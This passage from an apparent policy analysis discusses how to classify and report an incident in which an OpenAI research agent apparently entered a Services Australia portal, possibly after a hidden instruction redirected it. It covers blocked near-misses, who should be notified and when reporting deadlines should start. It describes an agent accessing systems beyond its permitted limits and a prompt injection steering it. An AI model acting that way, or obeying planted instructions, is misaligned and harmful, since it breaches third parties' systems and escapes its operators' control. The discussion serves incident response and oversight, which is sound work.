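| A hidden instruction caused the break-in | Cyber security incident only | Any legal duties remain; the advice on sharing control incidents no longer clearly applies | The attacker, then OpenAI for running an agent that strangers could redirect |
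| The gateway blocked the attempt | Control near-miss | OpenAI can share it with the US agencies, but might not tell Services Australia | Nobody for damage; OpenAI still has to explain the attempt |

The real case probably qualifies even if OpenAI never told the agent to stay out of closed systems, because a request to research medical spending implies using sources open to the researcher. The server's own restrictions do not determine whether it qualifies, since the definition concerns the limits OpenAI set.

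Services Australia would see the same intrusion in the first two cases. Only OpenAI could tell them apart, because only it holds the record of what the agent had read beforehand. OpenAI would also have an interest in the answer, because a hidden instruction moves the first share of blame to an unknown attacker. A specialist at the security vendor BeyondTrust makes a related objection in Lebanon 24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, which is that investigators often don't know an agent's intent during an incident. They have an identity, its permissions and a log of actions.

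A reporting duty should therefore depend on what the agent did to somebody else's system; the cause can be established later. Albanese's description of the Australian plan is consistent with this, since it covers both "misaligned behaviour" and cyber incidents. NIST is considering separate guidance on attacks against AI systems and on harm from unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Separate guidance makes sense for investigators, as long as the victim's right to be told doesn't depend on which guidance applies.

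The blocked attempt may be the most useful one to report, because the weakness in the portal would remain and the next visitor might not go through a gateway. But the advice on notifying outsiders covers systems that an agent has compromised or exploited, and a blocked agent would have done neither. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* argues for near-miss reports in a common format that organisations and countries can compare, covering the task, the limit crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. These reports would have to omit the details of any unrepaired weakness to avoid helping attackers.

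In TechRadar, the Mitiga executive mainly objects that the practices address AI companies and leave out their victims. By his count, about half of the roughly 30 incidents that four AI companies disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. He recommends that organisations make themselves easy for AI companies to contact, keep their logs for longer and report intrusions themselves. His company sells security products, but a monitored contact address costs very little.

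### When a reporting deadline should start

A US Senate bill would give large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Australia has not announced a reporting deadline. If a 72-hour deadline had applied to OpenAI from the day it recorded the break-in, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. Only better monitoring could have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the break-in.

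The effect of a 72-hour deadline depends on when the 72 hours begin. OpenAI told ITPro that it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts". If the 72 hours had begun only after that work was finished, OpenAI could have met the deadline and still sent its email in September. Counting from the first credible sign of unauthorised access would produce some false alarms, which agency staff would have to spend time checking. But Services Australia confirmed the weakness within two working days once it began looking.

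Australia is also considering some protection from penalties for companies that report promptly, according to HeadTopics. This could encourage early reports, as long as the protection covers the break-in and not a failure to investigate it afterwards. The law will also have to specify who receives the reports, because even if OpenAI had met a 72-hour deadline by writing to the same inbox, the Prime Minister's office might still have waited nine days. An early report can be short, since the affected site, the time of entry and a contact would be enough for the agency to start preserving its logs.
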